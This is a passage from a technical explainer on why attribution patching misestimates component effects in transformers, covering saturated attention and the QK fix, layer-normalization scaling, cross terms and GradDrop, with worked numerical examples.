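The first two rows describe the same experiment, because replacing z with its corrupted value makes the neuron output its corrupted value. The patched run and the true effect are therefore identical, and the rows differ only in whether the linear approximation includes the activation function. Leaving it out cuts the median error from 35.2% to 4.3% in Pythia-410M and from 35.4% to 6.2% in Pythia-2.8B. For these neurons, most of the typical error comes from the local nonlinearity, contrary to Zhang and Wang's claim. Kramár and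 colleagues had already scored neurons after the activation function because the metric is more linear there.

Results from the last layer of Pythia-410M support the same conclusion. No attention or MLP layers come after this layer's neurons to add curvature. With a single raw logit as the metric, Zhang and Wang nevertheless found an error of 33.3% for 128 of these neurons, measured before the activation function. The error rose to 40.9% with log-probability as the metric. The final softmax may account for some of the increase, although the confidence intervals overlap.

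For head outputs and the residual stream, the claim is almost true by definition. A head's output usually passes through a matrix and an addition before it reaches anything nonlinear, so the error in its gradient estimate has to come from further downstream. The residual stream results show how large downstream errors can be, at least when a patch replaces the whole vector at a position.

In GPT-2, the median estimate of L₃ also depends on depth, falling from 0.065 in layer 0 to 0.0001 in layer 11. Zhang and Wang attribute the drop to the shorter path from later layers to the output. Gemma-2-2B shows no such trend. Among the more important heads in Pythia-410M on IOI, the quadratic term is largest relative to the linear score in layers 11 to 15 of 24.

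### What this means for earlier corrections

Zhang and Wang say that earlier fixes fall short because they use only local curvature. That doesn't fit the method of Kramár and colleagues, which, for queries and keys, recomputes the attention softmax exactly and approximates only the rest of the network. This captures the softmax's higher-order terms, which a curvature estimate misses. A second part of the method drops gradients through later layers one at a time, so it isn't local either.

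The experimental comparison is also uncertain, because Zhang and Wang may not have tested the exact recomputation. They had no official code for this method and rebuilt it from the paper, but they describe the attention fix as linearizing the softmax in the backward pass, which is a different calculation.

They also patched heads only at the output, after the softmax, so their experiments don't measure how much error the softmax causes for queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues saw many of the most pronounced false negatives. Even if downstream curvature causes most of the error on average, saturation right next to a component could cause the worst individual misses.

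### Cross terms

So far, the error has been for one component patched alone. Adding linear scores to predict what happens when several components change together introduces another error. To second order,

joint effect − sum of linear scores ≈ Σᵢ ½δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ.

The first sum contains each component's separate error. The second contains the same cross terms that can make a circuit unfaithful even when it is built from exact scores.

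If we now treat x and y as two components in the example M = (x + y)², patching either one alone raises M from 1 to 4, a true effect of 3, while its linear score is 2. Patching both has an effect of 8, but the linear scores sum to only 4. Of the missing 4, 2 comes from the separate errors (1 for each component) and 2 from the cross term.

Here the two components interact even though the network only adds their outputs. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out that a linear merge has no mixed second derivative of its own, but later layers can introduce one. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding result for two edges that enter the same component. If patching the edges changes the component's input by Δm₁ and Δm₂, their interaction is Δm₁ᵀQΔm₂ plus a cubic remainder, where Q is the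 Hessian of the metric with respect to that input. They conclude that edges can't always be scored independently.

Exact ablations show that these interactions can be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven IOI heads in GPT-2 small. Three of them normally copy the right name to the output, and the other eight can take over from those three. Ablating all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each one separately. These effects are all exact, so better estimates for the individual heads wouldn't remove the discrepancy.

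Pairwise cross terms also may not account for all of the error. Gong and colleagues define an interaction for every subset of heads as the part of its joint effect that the smaller subsets within it don't explain. Eleven heads have 2,036 subsets of two or more, and only 55 of these are pairs.

The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text by looking up what followed the current token earlier. In four models, it compares the effects of ablating five of these heads, the rest of the larger group they belong to, and the whole group. The first two effects add up to well over the third. Different kinds of component can also interact. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions between a head and an MLP layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter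 model, though from only three cases.

Cross terms affect methods that patch groups of components, but not the ranking of components patched one at a time. Kramár and colleagues calculated the resulting error for subsampling, which patches random subsets. If components interact only in pairs and each enters a subset with probability p, the estimate for a component is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others, so smaller subsets reduce this bias.

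*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign, so the errors add up instead of cancelling when a researcher sums their scores.

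## Why can a saturated attention head look unimportant?

A query or key influences the output only through its head's attention weights. When the head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, the softmax that produces those weights is saturated, meaning that small changes to the query or key barely change the weights. The gradient and the linear score are then close to zero, even if patching the query or key would move the head's attention to a different position.

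The problem affects the head's queries and keys, and earlier components that act through them. It doesn't affect the head's value vectors or output, because their gradients don't pass back through this softmax.

### The sigmoid behind the softmax

Take one query and let a single key vary. Write s for that key's score and sⱼ for the scores of the other keys. The softmax weight on the key is

p = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = s − log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

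Here m is the key's score margin. With only one other key, it is the difference between the two scores. As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid of this margin. The sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), where p is the attention weight. It peaks at 0.25 when the weight is one half and shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose the margin is 6 on the clean prompt, so the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching the key lowers its score by 8, the margin becomes −2 and the weight falls to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The linear estimate of the drop is 8 times the initial slope, or 0.020, which is about 44 times too small.

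The estimated effect on the metric is too small by the same factor. Suppose the metric rises by 5 for each unit of attention that moves to this key from the others, and the rest of the network is linear. The true effect of the patch is then −4.39, but the linear score is −0.10. Saturation doesn't shrink every component's score this much, so a neuron with an accurate score of 0.2 would rank above this key.

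The table repeats the calculation for other starting and ending margins.

| Margin before | Margin after | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 |
| −6 | 2 | 0.878 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 |
| −2 | 6 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.400 | 0.356 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

When only the corrupted end is saturated, the linear score usually overestimates the effect instead. For a change from 0 to 6, the estimate uses the slope at 0, where the curve is steepest, and doesn't account for the flattening that follows. It predicts that the weight will rise by 1.5, which is three times the true change and impossible for a number that can't exceed 1. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda accepts this kind of error as less harmful than missing a component.

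The estimate for going from −2 to 6 is only 4% too small, because the curve first steepens and then flattens, and its average slope happens to be close to its initial slope. The first row uses the same two activations in reverse, from 6 to −2, and its estimate is 44 times too small.

Saturation also does little harm if the patch stays within one flat region, as in the last row. The relative error is large, but the weight hardly changes, so the key correctly ranks near the bottom of the list. Saturation is dangerous when a patch starts in a flat region and leaves it.

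On long prompts, most attention weights start in the lower flat region. At the end of a 1,024-token prompt, the average weight is 1/1,024, and a key with that weight has a margin of about −6.9. If patching raised its score by 8, its weight would rise to 0.745, but the linear estimate of the change would be 0.008, about 95 times too small. Most of these keys would never receive such a boost, so their small estimates are right, but the few that would are easy to miss.

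Patching a query changes the scores of all the keys at once, so the curve is no longer a single sigmoid. The derivative of weight i with respect to score j is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if i = j and −pᵢpⱼ otherwise. If one weight is 0.9975, the others add up to 0.0025, so none of these derivatives can exceed 0.0025 in magnitude. *Echo* (2026), a paper on associative recall, derives the gradient of a head's whole output with respect to its query and also finds that saturation suppresses this gradient.

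### Evidence that saturation hides components

Kramár and colleagues tested this explanation on their Pythia-12B rank plot for the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. They coloured each query and key by the largest change in any attention weight that patching it caused. Many of the false negatives showed large changes, so patching them redirected attention even though their scores were small.

The colours show how far the attention moved, not how flat the softmax was at the start, so they are only indirect evidence of saturation. A better test is to recompute the softmax exactly and leave the rest of the estimate unchanged. When Kramár and colleagues did this, they got substantially fewer false negatives, so much of the error came from the softmax.

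A small score for a query can be correct. If the clean and corrupted prompts produce the same query, the activation gap is zero and so is the true effect. The head can still matter on such a prompt pair, which is partly why Kramár and colleagues scored head outputs as well as queries and keys.

Saturation does not make gradient estimates inaccurate in every circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the linear scores were a good approximation for queries, keys and attention weights, as well as for head outputs. That experiment used a smaller model and a different task, and took the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Nanda expected the method to work poorly when a few crucial attention weights start very close to 0 or 1, and to work well when they move from, say, 0.3 to 0.7. The fifth row of the table is roughly the second case, and its estimate is only 11% too small.

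Later papers give reasons to expect saturation in other models, but most don't measure how much it distorts patching estimates. *SSA* (2025) argues that unusually large inputs make attention collapse onto a single token, whether or not that token is relevant to the task. In one of its examples, a model classified a whole sequence as positive based on one large value.

Attention scores come from multiplying the model's internal vectors by learned query and key matrices. If training lets the largest singular values of these matrices (roughly, how much they can stretch a vector) grow, the scores can grow too and saturate the softmax. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) proves that, for inputs of limited size, one constraint on the matrices keeps the softmax gradient above a fixed minimum, while a looser one lets it become arbitrarily small. How often attention saturates may therefore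 depend on how developers train a model, as well as on its size.

The recent error measurements don't isolate the effect of saturation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* covers models as large as Qwen3-32B, but reports only total errors for neurons and heads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* counts cases in recent Gemma, Llama and Qwen models where attention is spread over competing keys with similar contents. This differs from saturation because it can make the gradient vanish even when no single attention weight is near 1.

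### Recomputing the softmax for a query

Averaging the gradient over several points along the patch would capture the steep middle of the curve, but it would require more backward passes. Kramár and colleagues instead propose a correction called the QK fix. Because the softmax itself takes little compute, the QK fix calculates the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to what comes after them.

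Let α be the list of weights that a query gives to all the positions on the clean prompt, and α′ the list after the patch. The corrected score of the query is

(α′ − α) · ∂M/∂α,

where ∂M/∂α is the gradient of the metric with respect to the weights, taken on the clean prompt. The steps are:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save its queries.
2. Run the clean prompt, saving its keys and attention weights, and run the backward pass to get the gradient on those weights.
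3. Take the dot product of each corrupted query with the clean keys, and apply the softmax to get α′.
4. Subtract the clean weights and multiply the difference by the gradient.

In the running example, suppose there are two positions and the gradients on their weights are 5 and 0. If patching the query moves the margin from 6 to −2, the weights change by −0.878 and 0.878, so the corrected score is −0.878 × 5 = −4.39. This equals the true effect because the rest of the example network is linear.

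The saved gradient is useful here because it doesn't pass through the saturated softmax. A head's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so the metric can respond strongly to a change in the attention weights even when those weights respond only weakly to a small change in the query. The ordinary linear score multiplies these two sensitivities, so it can be small even when the attention weights strongly affect the metric.

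Recomputing the weights for all the queries takes about as much work as the attention step of one forward pass, because the method needs only one new list of weights for the query at each position.

### The shortcut for keys

Keys are harder because many queries use the same key. Patching the key at position t can change the attention weights at that position and every later one. The corrected score adds up the effects on all of them:

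Σᵢ (αᵢ′ − αᵢ) · ∂M/∂αᵢ,

where i runs over the queries that can attend to the key, and αᵢ′ is the list of weights for query i after the patch.

A prompt of T tokens has T keys in each head. Patching one key can affect up to T queries, and each affected query needs up to T new attention weights. Computing these weights directly for every key therefore takes work that grows as T³, whereas ordinary attention grows as T². At 1,024 tokens, T³ is about 1.07 billion and T² is about 1.05 million.

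Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the sigmoid again. The log-odds of a weight, log(p/(1 − p)), is exactly the score margin m. If patching the key changes its score for some query by Δs, then the new weight p′ satisfies

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + Δs.

One addition and one sigmoid therefore give the patched key's new weight, p′, without reapplying the softmax to the whole list. The other keys' scores haven't changed, so their weights keep the same proportions to one another and sum to 1 − p′.

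This means that the new list of weights doesn't have to be written out at all. Let g be the gradient on the clean weights, gₜ its entry for the patched key, and b = α · g the average of its entries weighted by the clean attention. The query's contribution to the key's score is

((p′ − p) / (1 − p)) × (gₜ − b).

The average b is the same for every key that a query can attend to, so the algorithm computes it once per query. Each query-key pair then takes a fixed amount of work, which reduces the total to T². An ordinary matrix multiplication of the corrupted keys by the clean queries gives the score changes Δs.

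With the same numbers as before, p = 0.9975, p′ = 0.119, gₜ = 5 and b = 4.988. The first factor is −355 and the second is 0.01236, so their product is again −4.39.

The example also shows a practical difficulty, because the formula multiplies a very large number by a very small one. In a more saturated head, where the correction matters most, a computer could round 1 − p to zero and then divide by it. Kramár and colleagues therefore do much of the calculation with logarithms. For the key with the highest score, they compute the log-odds directly from the scores instead of from p.

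### Cost and results

Correcting both queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, because a full forward pass includes the MLP layers as well as attention. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. By that count, plain attribution patching requires the computation of about four forward passes per prompt pair, and the corrected version requires less than six.

On the city prompt in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that most of the reduction in false negatives came from the QK fix, not from AtP\*'s other change, which deals with cancelling effects. They recommend attribution patching with the QK fix alone for attention components on a set of prompts, and the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair.

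Zhang and Wang report that their version of AtP\* reduced the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. But this is weak evidence about the QK fix, because the fix changes only the scores of queries and keys. It would not change the scores of the head outputs, which are what they measured.

### What the correction leaves linear

The new attention weights are exact, but the gradient on them still comes from the unpatched clean run, so the estimate still treats all later attention, MLP and normalization layers as linear. The exact weight change can also be much larger than the change implied by the linear score, so the correction may use that gradient to extrapolate further from the clean run.

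For a key, the formula also adds up the effects on separate queries. If patching the key changes a head's output at two positions and a later layer combines the two changes nonlinearly, the sum leaves out their interaction.

Correcting a saturated head's query score does not correct the scores of earlier components that act through that head. In the IOI circuit, a group of heads in layers 7 and 8 affects the answer by changing the queries of later heads, which then copy the right name. If one of those later heads is saturated, its softmax shrinks the gradient that reaches the earlier heads, so they can still look unimportant.

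Edge scores offer a way round this for direct connections. An edge from an earlier head to a later head's query has its own effect on that query, and the same method can recompute the softmax for it. The disadvantage is the cost, because each edge changes the query differently and needs its own set of weights. For edges into queries and keys, Kramár and colleagues calculate that the correction multiplies the work of combining the two ends by the smaller of

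(T + 1)/2 and k(1 + (T + 1)/(2d)),

where k is the length of a key vector and d is the length of the residual stream vector. In GPT-2 small, k is 64 and d is 768. The extra factor is 8 for a prompt of 15 tokens and about 107 for one of 1,023 tokens.

The final softmax can also saturate if the metric is a log-probability. Suppose that only two tokens are plausible and the right one leads by a logit margin of 6. A component whose patch cuts the margin by 4 lowers the log-probability by 0.124, while one whose patch raises it by 4 adds only 0.002. Their linear scores are the same size, 0.010, because the gradient measures only the slope at the starting point, where the curve is nearly flat. This saturation shrinks all components' scores by the same factor, so it distorts the ranking less than a saturated head does. But the scores don't distinguish components that could overturn a confident answer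 from those that could only make it slightly more confident. A logit difference avoids this problem because it is linear in the final logits.

### Neurons before their activation function

The same error can occur at an MLP neuron's activation function. GeLU, for example, is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. If a neuron's input rises from −3 to 2, its output rises by 1.96. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the linear estimate of this change is −0.06, which is 33 times too small in magnitude and has the wrong sign.

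The estimate is too large in the opposite direction. The slope at 2 is 1.09, so when the input falls from 2 to −3, the estimated change is −5.43, but the true change is −1.96. As with attention, the method overestimates the change when the patch ends in the flat region and can miss it when the patch starts there.

The simplest remedy is to score the neuron after its activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do. This is equivalent to the QK fix for attention, and it needs no extra computation because the corrupted run has already computed the neuron's new output.

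That remedy doesn't work for an edge into a neuron. The output saved from the corrupted run reflects changes in all of the neuron's inputs, while patching an edge changes only one of them. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose estimating the change Δz that the edge causes in the neuron's input, then applying the activation function f exactly. The edge's score becomes

(f(z + Δz) − f(z)) × ∂M/∂f(z).

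If an edge raises z from −3 to 2, this formula uses the true output change of 1.96. The estimate of Δz is still linear, but layer normalization is the only nonlinear step between the earlier component and z.

When each neuron is a separate component, the correction again adds no significant computation. When a whole MLP layer counts as one component, the method must compute a separate Δz for every neuron in it. This can multiply the computation for edges into that layer by up to the number of neurons, which is 3,072 in GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the extra computation is substantial on short prompts but barely matters on long ones, where edges into queries and keys account for most of the total. They don't test how much this edge correction improves the scores.

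## How much error does layer normalization cause?

In theory, layer normalization should cause little error when a patch changes one head or neuron, and a lot when it replaces the whole residual stream. But in the most direct test so far, removing every normalization layer from GPT-2 small did not make linear scores for residual-stream patches more accurate.

### A scale that every component shares

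For a residual stream vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, layer normalization computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β,

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β cause no error in a linear estimate, and researchers can merge them into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division by σ is nonlinear because σ depends on every entry of x. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the mean but still divides by the overall size of the vector.

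After layer normalization subtracts the mean, σ is proportional to the length of the resulting vector n. Apart from constants, the nonlinear step is therefore n/|n|, which keeps the direction of n and discards its length.

All earlier components add their outputs to the same vector, so they share one scale. Suppose component A supplies the 3 in the vector (3, 4) and component B supplies the 4. The vector's length is 5, so it normalizes to (0.6, 0.8). If a patch sets A's output to zero, the length falls to 4 and the normalized vector becomes (0, 1). B's contribution has risen from 0.8 to 1, although B's output hasn't changed. This amplification can offset part of an ablation, but it is only one source of self-repair. When Gong and colleagues held the scales fixed during ablations in GPT-2 small, the backup heads for IOI kept 81% of their response.

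### Why replacing the whole stream is a problem

Nanda explains the error by looking at the derivative in two directions. If n grows slightly along its own direction, |n| grows in proportion and n/|n| stays the same, so the derivative in that direction is zero. If n moves at right angles to itself, |n| doesn't change to first order, so the output changes as if |n| were constant. The linear estimate therefore ignores the part of a patch that lies along n and divides the rest by |n|.

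Treating layer normalization as approximately linear works well for small patches. Two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and most of the residual stream is unrelated to any one head's output. Zhang and Wang also treat normalization as approximately linear in its normal operating range.

A patch that replaces the whole stream removes the old vector and adds the new one. Removing the old vector is a change along n, and the gradient has no component in that direction. The estimate therefore includes the effect of adding the new vector but not the effect of removing the old one.

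The effect on the score is easy to calculate for a patch just before the final normalization. Let the metric M be a logit difference, which is linear in the normalized vector. Suppose the corrupted vector has the same length as the clean one, the cosine of the angle between them is c, and the corrupted prompt gives a logit difference of M′. Then

true effect = M′ − M,

linear score = M′ − cM.

Suppose a patch reduces the logit difference from M = 3 to M′ = 0, a true effect of −3. If the vectors are perpendicular, the patch's linear score is zero. If the angle between them is 60°, c = 0.5 and the score is −1.5, half the true effect.

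Nanda expected patches near the last layer to work almost perfectly, since little computation follows them, and blamed normalization when they didn't. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the scores were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for the outputs of the other layers and for individual heads. Nanda suggests a different cause for the first MLP layer's poor scores. The layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, which has only about 50,000 possible values and so may not vary smoothly.

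### Fixing the scale in the backward pass

Nanda proposes to remedy this by treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient. The forward pass stays the same, so the activations and the true effects don't change. In code, this takes a stop-gradient operation on the denominator, which prevents backpropagation from differentiating through it.

The estimate of the normalized vector then becomes n′/|n|, where n′ is the patched vector. The estimate is exact if n′ and n have the same length. In the final-layer example, the score becomes M′ − M = −3 at any angle.

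A fixed scale also reduces the compute needed for some edge scores. Kramár and colleagues point out that the direct path from one neuron to the input of a later neuron is then a fixed product of weights divided by the clean scale. A researcher can compute the product once and reuse it at every token position, which replaces a dot product across the full width of the residual stream with a single multiplication. However, the table of products can be many times larger than the MLP weights, so it requires more storage.

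### The error in two dimensions

Kramár and colleagues compared the two estimates in a toy model that does nothing except compute n/|n|. They set the clean vector to (1, 0) and the patched vector to (x, y), with y ≥ 0. Two dimensions are enough, because any two vectors lie in a plane. The three relevant results are:

- The true output is (x, y)/√(x² + y²).
- The plain linear estimate is (1, y), which doesn't depend on x.
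- The fixed-scale estimate is (x, y).

The error of each estimate is its distance from the true output:

plain error = √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²)),

fixed-scale error = |√(x² + y²) − 1|.

| Patched vector | Change | Plain error | Fixed-scale error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Turns by 90°, same length | 1 | 0 |
| (0.866, 0.5) | Turns by 30°, same length | 0.13 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | Same direction, half the length | 0 | 0.5 |
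| (0.9, 0.1) | Turns by 6° and shortens slightly | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| (1, 0.1) | Small addition at right angles | 0.005 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the true output is (0, 1), but the plain estimate is (1, 1), which still contains the whole old vector. In the third row, the patch only halves the length. Normalization undoes that completely, so the plain estimate is right and the fixed-scale estimate wrongly halves the output.

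The fourth row is closer to what happens when a patch changes a single head. The fixed-scale error is about eight times the plain error, because the patch shortens the vector and the fixed scale doesn't adjust.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that a fixed scale always helps if the cosine between the clean and patched vectors is below ½, meaning an angle of more than 60°, unless x is greater than 1. At smaller angles it often hurts, though it still helps if the two lengths are equal. The reason for the threshold becomes clear if we subtract the squared errors:

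(plain error)² − (fixed-scale error)² = (1 − x)(1 + x − 2c),

where c is again the cosine. For x between 0 and 1, the fixed scale is better whenever c is below (1 + x)/2, which is never less than ½. The rule has one more exception, for a much longer vector that points the opposite way. At (−4, 0), the plain error is 2 and the fixed-scale error is 3.

Kramár and colleagues didn't test the rule on a language model. They expected a fixed scale to help with residual-stream patches, but not with the much smaller components they studied. The toy errors are also distances between vectors, not errors in a metric. Even a large distance doesn't affect the metric if the metric doesn't depend on the direction of the error.

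### What a fixed scale can miss

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much error comes from holding the layer normalization scale fixed when estimating the direct effects of attention heads in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They removed each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this change with direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that divides the head's output by the scale saved from the unpatched run. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

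A small change in scale can cause an error this large. Suppose a head adds 1.2 to a logit and the rest of the stream adds 20. If removing the head reduces the scale by 2%, the contribution from the rest rises to 20/0.98 = 20.41. The logit falls by 0.79, but the fixed-scale estimate is 1.2. The ordinary gradient includes this rescaling to first order, so fixing the scale can make a head's score less accurate.

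The 49% figure probably overstates the problem for attribution patching with matched prompts, because removing a head usually changes the length of the stream more than replacing its output with a similar one. Measuring a logit difference instead of a single logit would usually reduce the error too, because the rest of the stream contributes less to the difference than to either logit.

Nanda also warns that fixing the scale is unprincipled if the model uses normalization to compute something. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer seem to use normalization this way. They have large output weights but shift all the logits by about the same amount. An equal shift to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so these neurons affect the probabilities mainly by changing the scale. A larger scale shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident.

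Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 medium with their averages. The model's loss rose, but the same ablation had no effect in a version without normalization. With a log-probability metric, a fixed-scale backward pass would give these neurons scores close to zero, which would be false negatives caused by the correction.

### Removing normalization from the model

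Baroni and colleagues also tested whether normalization is the main reason attribution patching is inaccurate for the residual stream. They replaced σ in each normalization layer with a constant, its average at the time of replacement, which leaves only linear operations and added constants. Replacing every σ at once ruins the model, so they did it one layer at a time and fine-tuned between replacements. They also added a term to the training loss to keep the residual stream's standard deviation similar across positions.

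This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but they ran the attribution patching test only on the smallest. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-2 small for the same 300 steps with its normalization intact. The control's validation loss was 3.01, compared with 3.08 for the copy without normalization and 3.10 for the original model.

The test used 480 IOI prompts with different names, places and objects, each paired with versions that put the names in other orders. For each pair, Baroni and colleagues patched the clean residual stream into the corrupted run, one position at a time, before each of the 12 layers. They compared the change in normalized logit difference with its linear estimate in all three models.

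The estimates were about equally accurate in all three models. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues added up the absolute errors over all positions, then subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the fine-tuned control. A positive result would mean removing normalization had helped. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, which shows no sign of improvement. They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

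This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that residual-stream scores are poor in GPT-2 small mainly because of normalization and would improve without it. The test is also demanding, because normalization should cause the most error for whole-stream patches. Such a patch changes the input to every later attention and MLP layer, so the error could arise in many other places.

But the experiment doesn't show that normalization causes no error in the original model, because fine-tuning also changed the rest of the network. Normalization gives attention and MLP layers inputs of a standard size, whatever the patch does to the residual stream. Without it, a patch can change the size of those inputs as well as their direction, which may cause larger changes in the inputs to softmax and the activation functions. The resulting errors could replace the ones that normalization used to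 cause. In the original model, errors from normalization could also partly cancel errors from other layers.

The error also depends on the choice of prompts. For vectors of equal length, the plain error in the toy model is 1 − c, so a cosine of 0.9 gives an error of only 0.1. IOI prompts that differ only in the order of their names may produce residual streams that point in similar directions, in which case normalization would cause little error, and unrelated prompts would be a harder test.

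The average could also hide an improvement in the last few layers, where fewer other nonlinearities remain after the patch. The standard deviation across layers was about three times the size of the average.

Evidence from other models doesn't settle the question. Zhang and Wang found much larger errors for the residual stream than for heads, which fits Nanda's argument, but their models had all their nonlinearities intact. For the outputs of whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 45.6%, about as high as for the residual stream in other models. An MLP layer's output is only one part of the stream, so errors this large can occur without replacing the entire stream.

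Researchers could repeat the experiment on the model in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which is the size of GPT-2. Replacing all 25 of its normalization layers with fixed linear maps raised its loss by only 0.0087. The model also uses sparsemax instead of softmax in attention, and LeakyReLU as its activation function. Both functions are piecewise linear, so the remaining sources of error would be different.

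Removing normalization changes the model and therefore the true effects, while fixing the scale in the backward pass changes only the estimates. The null result in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't show that Nanda's remedy fails on ordinary models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* uses fixed scales alongside other changes to the backward pass, but to capture joint effects rather than to match single ablations. A more direct test would score the same residual-stream patches in an unmodified model with and without fixed scales, then compare both sets of scores with the true effects.

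## What happens when effects cancel or the model compensates?

A component can raise the metric along one route through the network and lower it along another. Its true effect is what remains after the two partly cancel. If little remains, a small error in estimating either part can reduce the linear score to near zero. Cancellation often arises because later layers offset a change in an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. Much of this self-repair causes no error, because activation patching and the gradient both include it.

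### Paths through later layers

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change in one component can pass through or bypass each later layer. A component in the first layer of a 12-layer model has 11 later layers, so a change in it can reach the output along 2¹¹ = 2,048 paths. The path that bypasses all 11 layers carries the direct effect, and the other paths together carry the indirect effect.

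By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the gradients along these paths, so the linear score splits exactly into one term per path:

linear score = Σₛ ∇Mₛ·δ,

where s is the set of later layers that a path passes through and ∇Mₛ is the gradient along that path. Kramár and colleagues use this sum to explain false negatives that have nothing to do with saturated attention.

The only nonlinearities on the direct path are the final normalization and, if the metric is a log-probability, the final softmax. The indirect paths also pass through attention and activation functions, so most of the error should come from them.

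Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its true effect is 0.10. The table shows what happens if the linear score gets the direct part right and the indirect part slightly wrong.

| Estimate of the indirect part | Linear score | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.90 (exact) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.99 (10% too large) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| −0.81 (10% too small) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
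| −1.08 (20% too large) | −0.08 | 0.10 |

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate gets the direct part right but overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, the score is 0.01, ten times too small. In general, the relative error in the score is the relative error in the indirect part multiplied by |indirect effect| / |true effect|, which is 9 here. Cancellation only amplifies an error that some nonlinearity has already caused, so in a linear network the score would equal the true effect however closely the paths cancelled.

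The worst underestimates also occur only when the error happens to fall in a narrow range. In this example, the score's magnitude is a tenth of the true effect's or less only if the overestimate is between 10% and about 12%. A 20% overestimate gives the score the wrong sign but nearly the right magnitude, and researchers usually rank components by magnitude.

### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer's paths at a time. For a model with L layers, the steps are:

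1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts as usual and save the activations.
2. Choose a layer ℓ and run a backward pass in which the gradient on that layer's output is zero. The gradient can still go around the layer along the residual stream, but not through it.
3. Multiply each component's gradient by its activation gap. This gives a score without any of the paths through layer ℓ.
4. Repeat for every layer, average the absolute values of the L scores, and multiply by L/(L − 1).

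The result for one prompt pair is

GradDrop score = (1/(L − 1)) Σℓ |∇M₍ℓ₎·δ|,

where ∇M₍ℓ₎ is the gradient with layer ℓ dropped. The rescaling is needed because dropping the component's own layer removes all of its paths and always gives zero. Without it, GradDrop would shrink every direct effect slightly.

Suppose the component in the example is in a 12-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. The plain score is 0.01. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 1.00, and dropping each of the other ten gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is therefore (1.00 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10, ten times the plain score.

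The GradDrop score equals the true effect here only by coincidence. In a 36-layer model, the same component would score (1.00 + 0.34)/35 = 0.04. GradDrop moves such components up the list for verification but doesn't estimate the size of their effects.

GradDrop can also lower a score when nothing cancels. If a component's entire effect of 0.50 passes through one later layer of the 12-layer model, its GradDrop score is 0.45. If the effect has to pass through five later layers in turn, the score falls to 0.27, because dropping any of those layers removes the effect. Kramár and colleagues argue that this is rarely serious because most components' effects don't depend on most layers. They also expect few components' scores to more than triple, since that would require a lot of cancellation.

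GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each of the model's L layers, but no extra forward passes. Dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients at later layers, so an efficient implementation can reuse them and do only as much work as (L + 1)/2 full backward passes. For a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, that is 18.5 backward passes, or about 37 forward passes by Nanda's count. This is little compute compared with patching every neuron, but a lot for someone who wants only the top few components.

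### Evidence from Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. It substantially improved the ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly. To check whether cancellation was the cause, they calculated each neuron's direct effect ratio, the size of its direct effect divided by the size of its total effect (10 in the example above).

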